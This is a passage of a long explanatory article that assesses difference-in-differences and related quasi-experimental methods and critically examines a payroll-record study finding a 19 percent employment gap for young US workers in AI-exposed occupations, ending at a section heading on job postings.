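# How far to trust quasi-experimental estimates of generative AI's effects on jobs, productivity and learning

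## How effects are estimated without random assignment

Generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or sound on request, reached a mass public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most large-scale estimates of its effects on employment, productivity and learning come from quasi-experiments, which estimate an effect from differences that arose without random assignment. For example, a chatbot can do more of the work in some occupations than in others, and some companies bought an AI tool a year before their competitors. Researchers compare such groups before and after a date and attribute the gap that opens between them to AI. That inference depends on a few assumptions, which are much the same for payroll employment as for exam marks.

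A randomized trial gets around most of those assumptions. If a researcher randomly gives a chatbot to 250 of 500 workers, the two halves are alike on average in everything else, so a later difference in output comes from the chatbot or from chance. But nobody can use such a trial to find out whether AI has reduced the number of jobs for young programmers in the United States. The country has one labor market, and chatbots are already used throughout it. Even if a government could withhold them from a random half of workers, the two halves would compete for the same jobs, and a worker in the control group could lose her job because of a chatbot that others used. A trial that followed individuals for a few weeks would also miss how employers reorganize whole departments over several years.

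Random assignment is somewhat easier in schools, where a ministry could give an AI tutor to some schools by lottery. But pupils in the other schools would still have chatbots on their phones, and a trial of one tutor in forty schools is poor evidence of what would happen once every pupil, teacher and examiner in a country had changed their habits.

### Two groups, two dates

The standard substitute for random assignment is difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in an affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group. For example, an imaginary country might have some young workers in "exposed" occupations, where AI can do much of the work, and others in occupations where it can do little.

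| Young workers (thousands) | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| Unexposed occupations | 100 | 104 | +4 |

Employment in the unexposed row rose by 4,000 as the economy grew. If exposed occupations would also have gained 4,000 workers without AI, they would have grown from 200,000 to 204,000. They fell to 190,000 instead, so the estimated effect of AI is −10,000 − 4,000 = −14,000 jobs.

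That "if" is the parallel trends assumption, which holds that both groups would have changed alike had AI not arrived. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a survey of the method, write it with Y(0) for the outcome a group would have without the treatment, 1 and 2 for the dates, and E for an average:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | exposed] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | unexposed]

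Nobody can check the left-hand side, because the exposed group never had a second period without AI. The assumption allows the groups to differ in level for any reason, so one can start at 200 and the other at 100. It fails if a confounder (something other than AI that affects the outcome and differs between the groups) makes their outcomes diverge over the same months. A review of early labor-market research from Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists possible confounders, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and exposure to tariffs. The method also assumes that nobody acted on the event before it happened. If employers had stopped hiring in early 2022 because they expected chatbots, the "before" column would already include part of the effect.

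The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in numbers of workers or in percentages. Suppose that without AI both groups would have grown by the same percentage, rather than by the same number of workers. Unexposed occupations grew 4 percent, so exposed ones would have reached 208,000, and the shortfall is 18,000 instead of 14,000. Roth and colleagues point out that trends that are parallel in levels will generally not be parallel in logarithms, the scale of percentage changes. The table provides no basis for choosing between the two scales.

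With more than a handful of numbers, researchers get the same quantity from a regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + β(Dᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome for unit i (say, an occupation) at time t. The constant αᵢ for each unit accounts for lasting differences in level between units, and the constant φₜ for each date accounts for whatever happened to all units at once, such as a recession. Dᵢ is 1 for exposed units and 0 for the rest, and Postₜ is 1 after the event and 0 before, so their product is 1 only for exposed units after the event. The coefficient on that product, β, is the difference-in-differences, and εᵢₜ is everything else. Economists call this the two-way fixed-effects regression, after the two sets of constants. Applied to the table above, it gives a β of exactly −14.

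Employment in an occupation is very similar from one month to the next, which affects the margin of error. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) repeats the old finding that standard errors are too small when researchers ignore this similarity. Researchers usually "cluster" standard errors by unit (here, the occupation), which allows for any pattern of similarity within an occupation over time.

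### Following the gap through time

A single β averages over everything after the event. An event study replaces it with a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each period before and after:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + Σₖ βₖ(Dᵢ × 1[t is k periods from the event]) + εᵢₜ

The term 1[…] equals 1 in the period it describes and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually leave out the period just before the event (k = −1), so each βₖ measures how much the gap between the groups differs from the gap in that period. They then plot the coefficients over time. Coefficients after the event show how the effect grows or fades, and those before it should be close to zero if the groups were moving together.

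An example from Abadie and colleagues shows how a single estimate can hide changes in an effect over time. From 1969 on, American states introduced unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, at various dates. The one-number regression gives an effect of −0.22 divorces per thousand people a year, with a standard error of 0.16, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The event study shows divorce rising by about 0.3 per thousand for the first seven years, then dropping to about 0.4 below where it would have been, perhaps because couples whom the old law had held together separated first. An early effect of AI on hiring could also reverse, or build up slowly, and a study that ends two years after ChatGPT's release would measure only the early effect.

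### Exposure scores in place of a yes or no

No occupation is wholly exposed to AI or wholly safe from it, and employment records rarely show who uses a chatbot. Many studies therefore replace the 0-or-1 variable Dᵢ with an exposure score, which measures how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is used for. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, published one widely known set of scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023).

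They started from O\*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and had human raters and the language model GPT-4 sort the work into three classes. A task is E1 if a chatbot alone could cut the time it takes by at least half at the same quality. It is E2 if a chatbot alone could not do this but software built on one could. Everything else is E0. They mostly use a score called β (unrelated to the β in the regression), which counts an E1 task as one and an E2 task as a half. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, three E1 and four E2, therefore scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Counting only E1 would give it 0.3, and counting E2 in full would give 0.7. In practice, tasks O\*NET marks as core weigh twice as much as supplementary ones.

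By this measure, 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the jobs. Humans and GPT-4 picked the same class about 66 percent of the time, although their averages for whole occupations were closer. The measure rates barbers as fairly exposed, and it does not distinguish a task that AI helps a worker do from one it takes away.

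Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* calls AI exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement, and different scores rank some occupations quite differently. Eloundou and colleagues also found that better-paid occupations tend to score higher, so anything else that hits well-paid office work after 2022 will look like an effect of AI in a quasi-experimental regression.

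An exposure-based design compares units with high and low scores without observing who used AI. The equation barely changes:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + Σₖ βₖ(Eᵢ × 1[t is k periods from the event]) + εᵢₜ

Eᵢ is now the score, which ideally is not affected by what happens after the event. If Y is the logarithm of employment and βₖ is −0.10, employment in an occupation scoring 0.6 has fallen about 5 percent relative to one scoring 0.1, because the scores differ by 0.5.

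βₖ may differ from the average effect of exposure across occupations. Abadie and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known study of whether the potato's arrival in the Old World around 1700 raised population more in countries with more land suited to growing it. The regression slope over all 130 countries is 0.81. Separate estimates are 0.90 for Europe and 0.42 for Asia and Africa, and their average weighted by the number of countries is only 0.55. The slope for all countries is higher than this average because Europe had far more potato land and also a larger population effect per unit of that land. If heavily exposed occupations also respond more strongly per point of exposure, a regression on AI scores will give a slope above the average effect, and multiplying that slope by the score of a lightly exposed job will overstate the effect on that job.

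### Why a flat pre-trend is weak evidence

Researchers can't test parallel trends after the event, so they check whether the groups were following similar paths before it. A visible difference in that period, called a pre-trend, is evidence against the design. Finding no pre-trend supports the design, but less than many papers assume.

Two groups can follow parallel trends before a treatment and then diverge for a reason unrelated to it. Roth and colleagues borrow an example in which the average heights of boys and girls rise together until about 13 and then diverge. Boys in Jewish families have their bar mitzvahs at 13, so the ceremony would appear to affect height after a flat pre-trend, even though the divergence is caused by something else that begins at the same time.

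The other reason is statistical. The usual check tests whether any coefficient before the event differs significantly from zero, and it can easily miss a real drift when the data are noisy. Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* illustrates this with a simple case that has one period on each side of the reference period, equally noisy estimates, no true effect and a steady drift between the groups. Because the drift is as large after the event as before it, if the check has a 50 percent chance of detecting the drift, there is also a 50 percent chance of finding a "significant" effect of a treatment that did nothing, compared with the 5 percent chance that a 95 percent confidence interval is supposed to allow.

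Roth then searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with event-study graphs, 12 of which had the data and detail he needed. For each of the 12, he calculated how steep a straight-line drift would have to be for the usual check to catch it 80 percent of the time. A drift of that size would often bias the estimate by about as much as the effect the paper reported, and sometimes by more. With drifts that the check would catch half the time, in the worst case a nominal 95 percent confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24 percent of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out.

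Estimates that pass the check can even be more biased than estimates overall. An event study measures every coefficient against the same reference period. Suppose the gap between the groups is drifting upward, and by chance the gap measured in the reference period is too low. The earlier coefficients then look closer to zero, so the study passes, and the later coefficients look too high, so the effect is exaggerated. In most of Roth's 12 cases, the bias was larger among simulated samples that passed than among all samples, by as much as 48 percent for the average effect. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a simulation study for information-systems researchers, shows the same mechanism. In its simulations with a sample of 1,000, the check detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period in only 63 percent of runs.

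Roth's numbers cover only straight-line drifts, and they come from 12 papers that had already passed peer review, which may favor studies whose checks were too weak to find anything. Abadie and colleagues accept the statistical point but still think that checking is likely to do more good than harm, because it catches some bad designs. That seems right, provided the author also reports what size of drift the check would have missed.

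*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) replaces the pass-or-fail check with a range. It allows the groups to depart from parallel trends after the event, but by no more than M times the largest departure between consecutive periods before it. If the gap between the invented country's two groups had never moved by more than 5,000 workers from one year to the next before ChatGPT, the first-year effect of −14,000 would become a range from −19,000 to −9,000 with M = 1. With M = 2, the range would run from −24,000 to −4,000, and at M = 2.8 it would reach zero. The actual procedure widens the range further to account for sampling error, and each later year allows another departure, so the ranges widen over time.

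The documentation for their software, *HonestDiD*, uses the example of US states that widened access to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in 2014. With M = 1, the expansion raised the share of poor childless adults with insurance by between 1.7 and 7.2 percentage points in its first year. With M = 2, the interval runs from −0.1 to 8.8, which just includes zero. Readers can therefore be sure of the effect only if they find it far-fetched that 2014 brought shocks twice as bad as anything in the preceding years. This is harder to judge for ChatGPT, because a calm period before its release doesn't guarantee that late 2022 was calm too, and choosing M requires knowing what else was happening in those months.

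### When units adopt at different dates

ChatGPT's release date was the same for everyone, but companies and software teams adopt particular tools at different times, which economists call staggered adoption. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), for example, follows open-source projects that began using Cursor, an AI code editor, at different times. The two-way fixed-effects regression can also be used here, with the treatment variable switching on for each project at its own date, but its estimates can be badly wrong.

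Abadie and colleagues reproduce an example with two units and three periods. Without treatment, both units would have an outcome of zero in every period. Treatment raises the outcome by 1 in a unit's first treated period and by 4 after that.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (from period 2) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Late adopter (from period 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The regression gives an estimate of −0.5 even though every true effect is positive. This estimate is the average of two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, the early adopter gains 1 and the untreated late adopter gains 0, so the comparison correctly gives 1. Between periods 2 and 3, the late adopter gains 1. The regression compares it with the early adopter because the early adopter's treatment status does not change. But the early adopter gains 3 in that time as its own effect grows, so the comparison gives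 1 − 3 = −2. The average of 1 and −2 is −0.5.

Roth and colleagues report that Andrew Goodman-Bacon proved this happens in general. The regression's estimate is a weighted average of all such two-by-two comparisons, including what economists now call "forbidden comparisons", which use already-treated units as controls. These comparisons bias the estimate when effects change with time since adoption. The effects of AI tools probably do change this way, because people learn to use the tools and the tools improve.

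To fix this, Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect at each date for each group of units that adopted together, comparing the group only with units that have not adopted yet or never do. The researcher then averages these effects using weights she chooses. In the example, this gives an effect of 1 for the early adopter in period 2 and no estimate for period 3, when no units are left for comparison. The separate estimates are noisy when the groups are small, as in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, where many adoption groups contain fewer than 100 projects.

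Abadie and colleagues doubt that the problem seriously distorts many real studies. In the divorce data, the simple regression gives −0.22 and the average of the event-study effects is −0.28. These estimates are close partly because many states never changed their law during the period. The problem is most worrying where nearly every unit eventually adopts, which may well happen with AI tools.

Synthetic difference-in-differences addresses a different weakness, the choice of comparison group. The researcher weights the unexposed units so that their average ran parallel to the exposed group before the event, gives more weight to the earlier periods that most resemble the later ones, and then runs the two-way regression with those weights. This helps when no single occupation or country is an obvious match. However, a flat pre-trend can no longer count as a test of the design, because the researcher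 chose the weights to produce it.

### A gap between groups is not a loss of jobs

Even a flawless difference-in-differences study measures a relative effect, the gap that opens between two groups. Newspaper readers and finance ministers mostly want to know the total change in the economy, which can be very different. Three possible effects of AI on 100 workers in exposed jobs and 100 in unexposed jobs illustrate the difference.

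| | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | Gap in growth | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five exposed workers move to unexposed jobs | 95 | 105 | −10 points | 0 |
| Five exposed workers lose their jobs | 95 | 100 | −5 points | 5 |
| Five jobs disappear in each group | 95 | 95 | 0 | 10 |

The gap is largest in the first row, where no jobs are lost overall, and disappears in the last row, where the most jobs are lost. In the first row, each mover counts twice, as a loss to the exposed group and a gain to the comparison group. That gain is a spillover, an effect of AI on the comparison group, and Roth and colleagues note that the standard framework assumes there are no spillovers. In the last row, the job losses are common to both groups, so the date constant φₜ absorbs them along with the effects of recessions and interest rates.

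More data of the same kind will not solve this problem. To get from the gap to a total effect, a researcher has to know or assume how AI affected the comparison group, for instance by tracking where workers went after leaving exposed jobs. Estimates of benefits have the same problem. If a company's sales staff with AI win customers from colleagues without it, the measured productivity gain is partly a transfer of sales from one group to the other.

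### AI systems that write policy papers

The regressions above take only a few lines of code, and AI systems now run them by the hundred. In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) examined papers from APE, economist David Yanagizawa-Drott's automated system for writing evaluations of public policies. About 74 percent of them mentioned difference-in-differences at least three times, compared with about 35 percent of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers. He attributes this to the method looking mechanical, although doing it well requires judgment about timing and comparison groups.

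*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a separate study of 912 papers from the same project, also reports a figure of 74 percent, but for the share of papers that use difference-in-differences as their main strategy. The share is high partly because the system searches for policy changes that suit the method. The AI papers scored 3.84 out of 5 for execution, compared with 4.38 for 41 papers from two leading economics journals. The two groups did not differ significantly on robustness and sensitivity checks.

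## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs in US payroll records

ADP, an American payroll company, serves firms that employ more than 26 million workers. Its monthly records show workers' ages, employers and, for most of them, job titles, so researchers can follow young people in particular occupations with very little delay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a sample of these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, one of the most widely discussed exposure-based studies of AI and jobs. In their August 2026 revision, they find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the economy.

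### Who is in the sample

Employers join and leave ADP, so changes in a simple count of workers in its records would partly reflect ADP gaining or losing clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore keep only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This balanced panel covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. A smaller panel of firms with records since January 2018 covers more of the period before ChatGPT.

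Surviving firms tend to grow faster than average. Employment in the main panel rose 6.3 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 3.1 percent for all US nonfarm payrolls. The panel also excludes every company founded after January 2021 and has very few firms with fewer than ten employees. If start-ups hired the young programmers whom older companies turned away, the panel would miss those hires. The results look similar when the sample includes firms that joined or left ADP, but that sample still excludes firms that never used ADP.

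About 30 percent of workers in the records have no job title, so they can't be given an exposure score. The 2025 versions of the study dropped these workers. The revision instead gives each worker their most recent earlier title or, if there is none, their next one. In June 2026, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 8 percent below its November 2022 level with those workers dropped, 7 percent below with titles filled only from earlier records, and 12 percent below with titles filled in both directions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the choice does not drive their findings. Employment falls under all three methods, but the fall is half again as large when titles are filled in both directions as when the workers are dropped.

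Part of the difference may be an artifact of filling in missing job titles from later records. Someone without a title in 2022 has years of later records that could supply one, while someone hired in May 2026 has almost none, so the method adds more people to the early months than to the late ones. This should lower measured growth in every group of occupations, and so affect the gap between groups less than the growth measured in each.

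The study measures exposure with the β score that Eloundou and colleagues built from GPT-4's sorting of tasks, and it divides occupations into quintiles. The least exposed quintile includes laborers, cleaners and forklift drivers, and the most exposed includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a monthly update of the study, counts each occupation equally when forming the quintiles, so the least exposed group has only 6.4 percent of workers and the most exposed has 38.3 percent. The largest occupation in the study's most exposed quintile is chief executives, ahead of customer service representatives, which suggests that ADP's matching of job titles to occupations is fairly rough.

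### How 11 and 10 make 19

The headline figure takes only a few numbers, all for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Occupations | Share of young employment, November 2022 | Change to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 57% | −11% |
| Three least exposed quintiles | 43% | +10% |
| All | 100% | −2% |

If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, it would be 1.10 times its starting level. It is actually 0.89 times that level, which is 19 percent lower than it would have been (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This is a difference-in-differences in ratio form, and it assumes that both groups would have grown by the same percentage without AI.

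Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, 57 were in exposed jobs and 43 were in less exposed jobs. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen by only two. If exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as the others, the 57 would have become 63, which is 12 more than the actual number. But some of the people who might have filled those 12 jobs probably took less exposed jobs instead, and the gap counts each of them twice, once as a loss in exposed jobs and once as a gain in the others.

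Workers of this age made up only 7.4 percent of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, so the gap has little effect on the totals. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

### Three headline figures in a year

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 13 percent relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations in the first version of their study, from August 2025, and 16 percent in the November version. The current figure is 19 percent. The first two figures come from a regression that adjusts for what happened at each firm, while the third is the simple ratio above, so the three don't form a single trend. By the simple ratio, the shortfall was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. It has therefore widened by 4 points since then, and the other 2 points of the rise from 13 to 19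 percent come from the change of measure.

Even that split uses older figures that overstate the decline. The regression gives its results in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. In November the estimate was a decline of 15 log points. Since e^−0.15 = 0.86, employment in exposed jobs had fallen by 14 percent relative to the least exposed jobs. The published 16 percent matches e^0.15 = 1.16, which is the rise in employment in the least exposed jobs relative to the exposed ones. The August figure seems to come from the same conversion, because the underlying estimate of −11.7 log points is a fall of 11 percent. If the rise to 19 percent is measured from 11 percent, half of it comes from the change of measure.

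The regression has this form, estimated separately for each age group:

log E[y_fqt] = α_fq + β_ft + γ_qt

Here y_fqt is the number of workers in that age group at firm f, in exposure quintile q, in month t. β_ft absorbs anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, such as higher borrowing costs or a lost customer, and α_fq accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs. γ_qt then measures the change in a quintile's employment since the reference month, relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firm. Controlling for firm-wide changes matters because young people in exposed jobs may work disproportionately at firms that were shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI.

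For the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the table that links ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and filled in the missing job titles. The firm-adjusted estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds then changed as follows, in log points.

| | August 2025 version | Same firm filters, repaired data to June 2026 | Looser filters, repaired data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |
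| Fourth quintile | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The estimate behind the original headline shrank by more than half, even though the data now cover eleven more months in which the raw gap widened. With the original specification, the 2026 headline would have been a 5 percent decline, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated decline for the fourth quintile persisted, but it is now larger than the decline for the most exposed quintile, the opposite of what would be expected if exposure to AI is the cause.

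Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure this sensitivity but don't explain it. It may come from the design, which compares each firm's exposed jobs with its least exposed jobs, a group that holds few of the sample's workers. The original filters required a firm to employ an average of only about two young workers in each quintile. At a firm near that minimum, a new occupation code for one person can halve or double the number of young workers in a quintile. The simple ratio is less sensitive because it pools the top two quintiles into one group and the bottom three into another, so a worker whose code moves from the fifth quintile to the fourth stays in the same group.

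*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the revision, acknowledges that the firm-adjusted estimates now depend more on how the model is specified. The researchers prefer the ratio because it "requires no modeling choices". The ratio avoids a regression, but they still had to decide where to split the five quintiles and how to fill in missing job titles. It also does not adjust for shocks to particular firms, an adjustment that the 2025 versions had presented as a strength.

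### The education control

The revision also tests the gap against characteristics of occupations. For each of about 600 occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate the percentage change in employment of young workers from November 2022 to June 2026. They estimate how much lower growth was in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. The resulting estimates differ from the 19 percent because they compare only the top and bottom quintiles and measure the gap in percentage points of growth. Standard errors are in brackets.

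| Controls (ages 22–25) | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.193 (0.033) |
| Exposure to interest rates | −0.178 (0.041) | −0.174 (0.038) |
| Remote work, from job postings | −0.152 (0.046) | −0.185 (0.047) |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −0.173 (0.040) | −0.171 (0.037) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.059 (0.075) |
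| Interest rates, job postings and college share together | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.051 (0.075) |

Controlling for interest rates and remote work barely changes the estimate in these regressions, although outside researchers dispute both points. Controlling for college share halves the estimate in the longer panel and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the shorter one. It also makes the estimate much less precise. With all three controls, the 95 percent confidence interval in the longer panel runs from about −0.19 to +0.03, which includes both zero and the full original gap. The regressions therefore can't establish whether the gap disappears or survives among occupations with similar education.

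Precision is low because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates. There are therefore no highly educated, barely exposed jobs to compare with software development or accounting, and the regression relies mostly on occupations with few graduates.

Whether the regression should control for college share is disputed. If something other than AI hurt the job market for young graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic, then college share is a confounder and −0.091 is the better estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that education may instead be a channel through which AI acts. Chatbots are best at knowledge that people write down and teach in courses, so the jobs that require a degree are also the jobs that AI threatens. Controlling for college share would then remove part of AI's effect, and −0.179 would be the better estimate. Brynjolfsson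 and colleagues present the two estimates as the ends of a range.

"Channel" is a loose word here, because the college shares date from 2017 and AI cannot have changed them. Controlling for them can remove a real AI effect only if they capture some exposure that the exposure score misses. That is plausible, since the score is a language model's guess about tasks, but the same argument could be made against any control that happens to correlate with exposure. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that score high on the study's own index of codified knowledge, but this pattern is no longer statistically significant after controlling for college share, so the index doesn't settle the question.

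Splitting the sample by the share of graduates in each occupation is more informative. In occupations where over 70 percent of workers are graduates, employment declined overall and differed little between more and less exposed jobs, which looks like a problem for graduates in general. But in occupations where fewer than 30 percent are graduates, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, a difference visible for workers up to age 30. A shock to graduates cannot easily explain that difference, so education probably accounts for only part of the gap.

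### A gap that was already closing

In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure scores had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models spread, even during the pandemic, though they noted that the most exposed quintile had grown more slowly since about 2020. The revision describes this pre-trend much more openly. When the comparison between the top and bottom quintiles starts in 2018, the exposed occupations pull ahead during the pandemic, partly because hiring fell less in office jobs than in hands-on ones, then lose ground from mid-2020.

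| | Gap relative to 2018–2019 | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | +13 points | +13 |
| November 2022 | about 0 | −13 |
| June 2026 | −17 points | −17 |

The gap fell 30 points from its peak, and the first 13 only reversed the pandemic rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal cannot explain the other 17. If exposed occupations had only been losing their pandemic gains, the gap should have stabilized when it returned to its old level in late 2022. It kept falling for more than three years, including while interest rates stabilized and then declined.

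This is a sound argument against simple reversion but a weaker one that AI caused the fall, because the speed of the fall hardly changed. From mid-2020 to November 2022 the gap fell by 13 points in about 29 months, or 5.4 points a year. After ChatGPT's release it fell by 17 points in 43 months, or 4.7 points a year. Extending the earlier decline in a straight line to June 2026 would have predicted a further fall of 19 points, slightly more than what happened.

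If Rambachan and Roth's multiplier M is applied to the earlier pace of 5.4 points a year, an M of about 0.9 is enough to make the 17-point fall compatible with no AI effect, even before allowing for sampling error. A much lower M would be enough if it were applied to the larger jump of early 2020.

A straight-line forecast is not obviously correct either. The earlier decline had a natural end point, and it would be a coincidence if another cause had taken over at the same pace just as that one ran out. Such a coincidence is possible when several forces act on the same occupations, and the study's own account of timing is consistent with one. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update found that with the broadest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that non-AI factors probably drove the earlier ones. The 19 percent figure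 includes those earlier declines because it covers the whole period since November 2022.

### Evidence for an AI explanation

The gap is concentrated among young workers, which is the best evidence that AI caused it. Without controls, the difference between the most and least exposed quintiles is −0.179 at ages 22–25, −0.048 at 26–30 and −0.014 at 31–34, and it stays close to zero for older groups. A general fall in demand for office work should also have affected older workers in the same occupations, so they serve as a kind of placebo test.

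That test does not cover causes that act through hiring. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed across the American labor market, and slower hiring most hurts people who don't yet have a job. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter the labor market at 22 or later, the ages in question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the numbers for the younger group are small and volatile.

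Their data on hiring and departures show that the gap opened through hiring. After 2022, the hiring rate for young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind the rate in the least exposed jobs, while their departure rate fell at least as much. This counts against the idea that companies dismissed junior staff and replaced them with chatbots. It is consistent with companies no longer filling junior vacancies because AI could do the work, but also with companies doing so for other reasons.

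The study's most direct evidence about mechanism comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with the chatbot Claude by occupational task. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, such as formatting a document, and as augmentation if the user works with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included an occupation's automation, augmentation and total use in one regression. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. The association shrank to under 4 points at ages 26–30 and to less than 1 point for workers over 50. Augmentation had no significant association with employment among young workers and a small positive one among workers over 40.

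One would expect roughly this pattern if AI were replacing junior work, and neither interest rates nor remote work obviously predicts it. The result also holds with newer usage data from September 2025 to April 2026, which give a coefficient of 8 points instead of 10. However, the regression doesn't control for college share, the one variable that substantially weakens the main estimate. All the usage data date from 2025 or later, after much of the employment change. A department that had stopped hiring juniors for other reasons might well hand their routine tasks to a chatbot, and the occupation would then score high on automation because it had fewer young workers.

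In the panel that starts in 2021, the estimated gap is −0.193 for everyone, −0.190 without computer occupations and −0.166 without technology firms, so software companies alone don't explain it. The most exposed quintile also shows declines under five other exposure scores. Young workers' employment in that quintile fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, but those states probably also differ in their industries. Base pay has diverged little by exposure, even for new hires. Wages may adjust slowly, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

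Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators" and not as causal estimates. In the first version, they were less cautious and called the evidence consistent with AI "beginning to have a significant and disproportionate impact" on entry-level workers. The added caution is appropriate, because the age pattern and the automation result make it reasonable to suspect that AI contributed but don't show how many of the 19 points are due to it.

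### Payroll records against a national survey

All of these estimates describe firms that use ADP. To see whether the gap exists nationally, Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked two Census Bureau surveys. The monthly Current Population Survey was too small, with only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. The American Community Survey is much larger, but its latest data are for 2024.

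In the survey, employment of young workers grew less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed quintile from 2022 to 2024, by 2.2 percentage points (−2.2, 95 percent confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1). The payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points over the same period, which is six times as large and far outside that interval. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, narrows its gap to 1.9 points, so part-time and self-employed workers do not explain the difference between the two sources.

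Some of the difference between the payroll and survey estimates may come from the survey. The Census Bureau revised its population weights for 2024, mainly because of new immigration estimates, and it advises against comparing totals across years where possible. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's gap among full-time employees from 1.9 to 4.2 points, which still leaves about 9 points unexplained.

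The disagreement varies greatly between sectors. The figures below are growth in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed, in percentage points.

| Sector (ages 22–25, 2022–2024) | Survey | Payroll records |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods production | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |
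| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 |

The best outside support for the study comes from professional services, information and finance, where its results closely match the national survey, which also shows a large and statistically significant gap. A Census Bureau study of government records by age and industry finds a pattern in the same direction. But those three industries account for 34 percent of young workers in the ADP sample and only 22 percent in the survey.

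The sector figures also show that, through 2024, the payroll gap was much larger than the survey gap mainly because ADP's clients added young people in manual and service jobs, the least exposed group, much faster than the country did. In the survey of full-time employees, the number of young workers in the least exposed jobs barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while in the payroll records it grew by between 11 and 17 percent in every sector. Subtracting the 13-point payroll gap from that growth puts the change in the most exposed jobs somewhere between −2 and +4 percent, close to the survey's −2 percent.

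The raw gap between the top and bottom quintiles in the payroll records has since grown to about 20 points, and there are no survey data yet to compare with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the size of their estimates to the whole economy, particularly because employment may have moved to firms outside the sample. In that case, some of the young workers whom ADP's clients did not hire are doing the same jobs elsewhere.

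## Interest rates, remote work and the date the decline began

In the payroll records, employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs started falling relative to that of their peers in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. In those years, companies also let staff work from home, technology firms hired heavily and then stopped, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) raised interest rates, and a change in US tax law made software development more expensive. All of these could have hurt largely the same workers as AI.

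### The turn in job postings

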